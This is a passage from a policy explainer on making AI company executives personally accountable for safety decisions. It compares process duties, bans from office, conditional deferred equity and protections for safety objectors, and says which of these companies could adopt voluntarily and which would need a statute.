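Developers could move to another country, but they would still want American and European customers. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the new body had certified it. A regulator could also refuse to certify a model from a company run by someone it had banned, which would make the ban effective abroad without extradition. Neither measure would stop people from downloading models whose weights are public, and Thomas accepts that determined users would get around any block.

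### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by process | The chief executive is in breach on Monday if he has not recorded his reasons and told the board | Box-ticking | Companies in part, but penalties need a statute |
| Ban from office | He can no longer run a frontier AI developer | He may keep control through his shares | Statute |
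| Deferred equity | He loses shares he has not yet received | Founders already own most of theirs | Companies, for new awards |
| Protection for objectors | The head of safety can object without risking her job or shares | Hard to prove why someone lost a job | Both |

Penalizing executives for skipping required steps could deter carelessness more than penalizing them only when harm results, because it could catch more of them. If one careless release in 100 leads to serious harm, a penalty that depends on harm can reach at most 1% of careless executives. If a regulator checks the records of half of all releases, a penalty for skipping required steps could reach up to 50% of those who skip them. The same penalty would then deter up to 50 times as strongly, and the regulator would not have to wait for serious harm before acting.

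LawAI, a legal research group, worries that developers will focus on meeting formal requirements instead of working out what would make their systems safe. A chief executive could record a reason, tell the board and still make a reckless decision. Duties to follow a process therefore work best when outsiders can also check the decision itself, for example by repeating the filter tests.

Deferred equity suits AI companies because their executives can make so much from shares. Suppose a chief executive has been promised $500 million of shares over the next five years, and the directors can cancel them if he releases a model without following the agreed procedure. He could lose 50 times the bill's maximum $10 million penalty for a single violation. Deferral without that condition might do harm, because a fast launch could raise the value of the shares. Directors whom he cannot remove should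 also be the ones who decide whether to cancel them.

A head of safety who would lose $20 million of unvested shares if the company dismissed her has a strong reason to keep quiet, even though California law protects some whistleblowers. Letting her keep the shares if she is dismissed after raising a safety objection would remove much of that pressure. It would also give a poor performer a reason to raise one, so the company would need an independent person to decide whether the objection was made in good faith.

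### What could start now and what needs a law

Companies could adopt much of this without legislation. They could publish the two statements, naming the people who hold the roles, require written reasons for overruling the head of safety, and give that person the power to delay a launch for two weeks. They could also add cancellation terms to new share awards and let outside evaluators read the records. Named responsibility would fit the internal controls and board oversight that six AI companies promised in the voluntary White House accord (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

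If a large developer put these rules in its published framework, California could fine the company for breaking them. But the company could later weaken the framework, and directors close to the founder may not enforce it. Only a statute can bind the company to rules it cannot rewrite, let a regulator fine or ban executives, force the company to hand over its records, or stop it from insuring executives against fines.

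Thomas thinks an industry body would also need a statute to make its rules binding and to protect its members from antitrust law. He suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry.

American states could try to act first, but the FRONTIER Act would prevent them from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or the disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks. So a state probably could not make developers publish a map of who is responsible for safety. It might still be able to ban a reckless executive, although a developer would probably challenge such a law in court.
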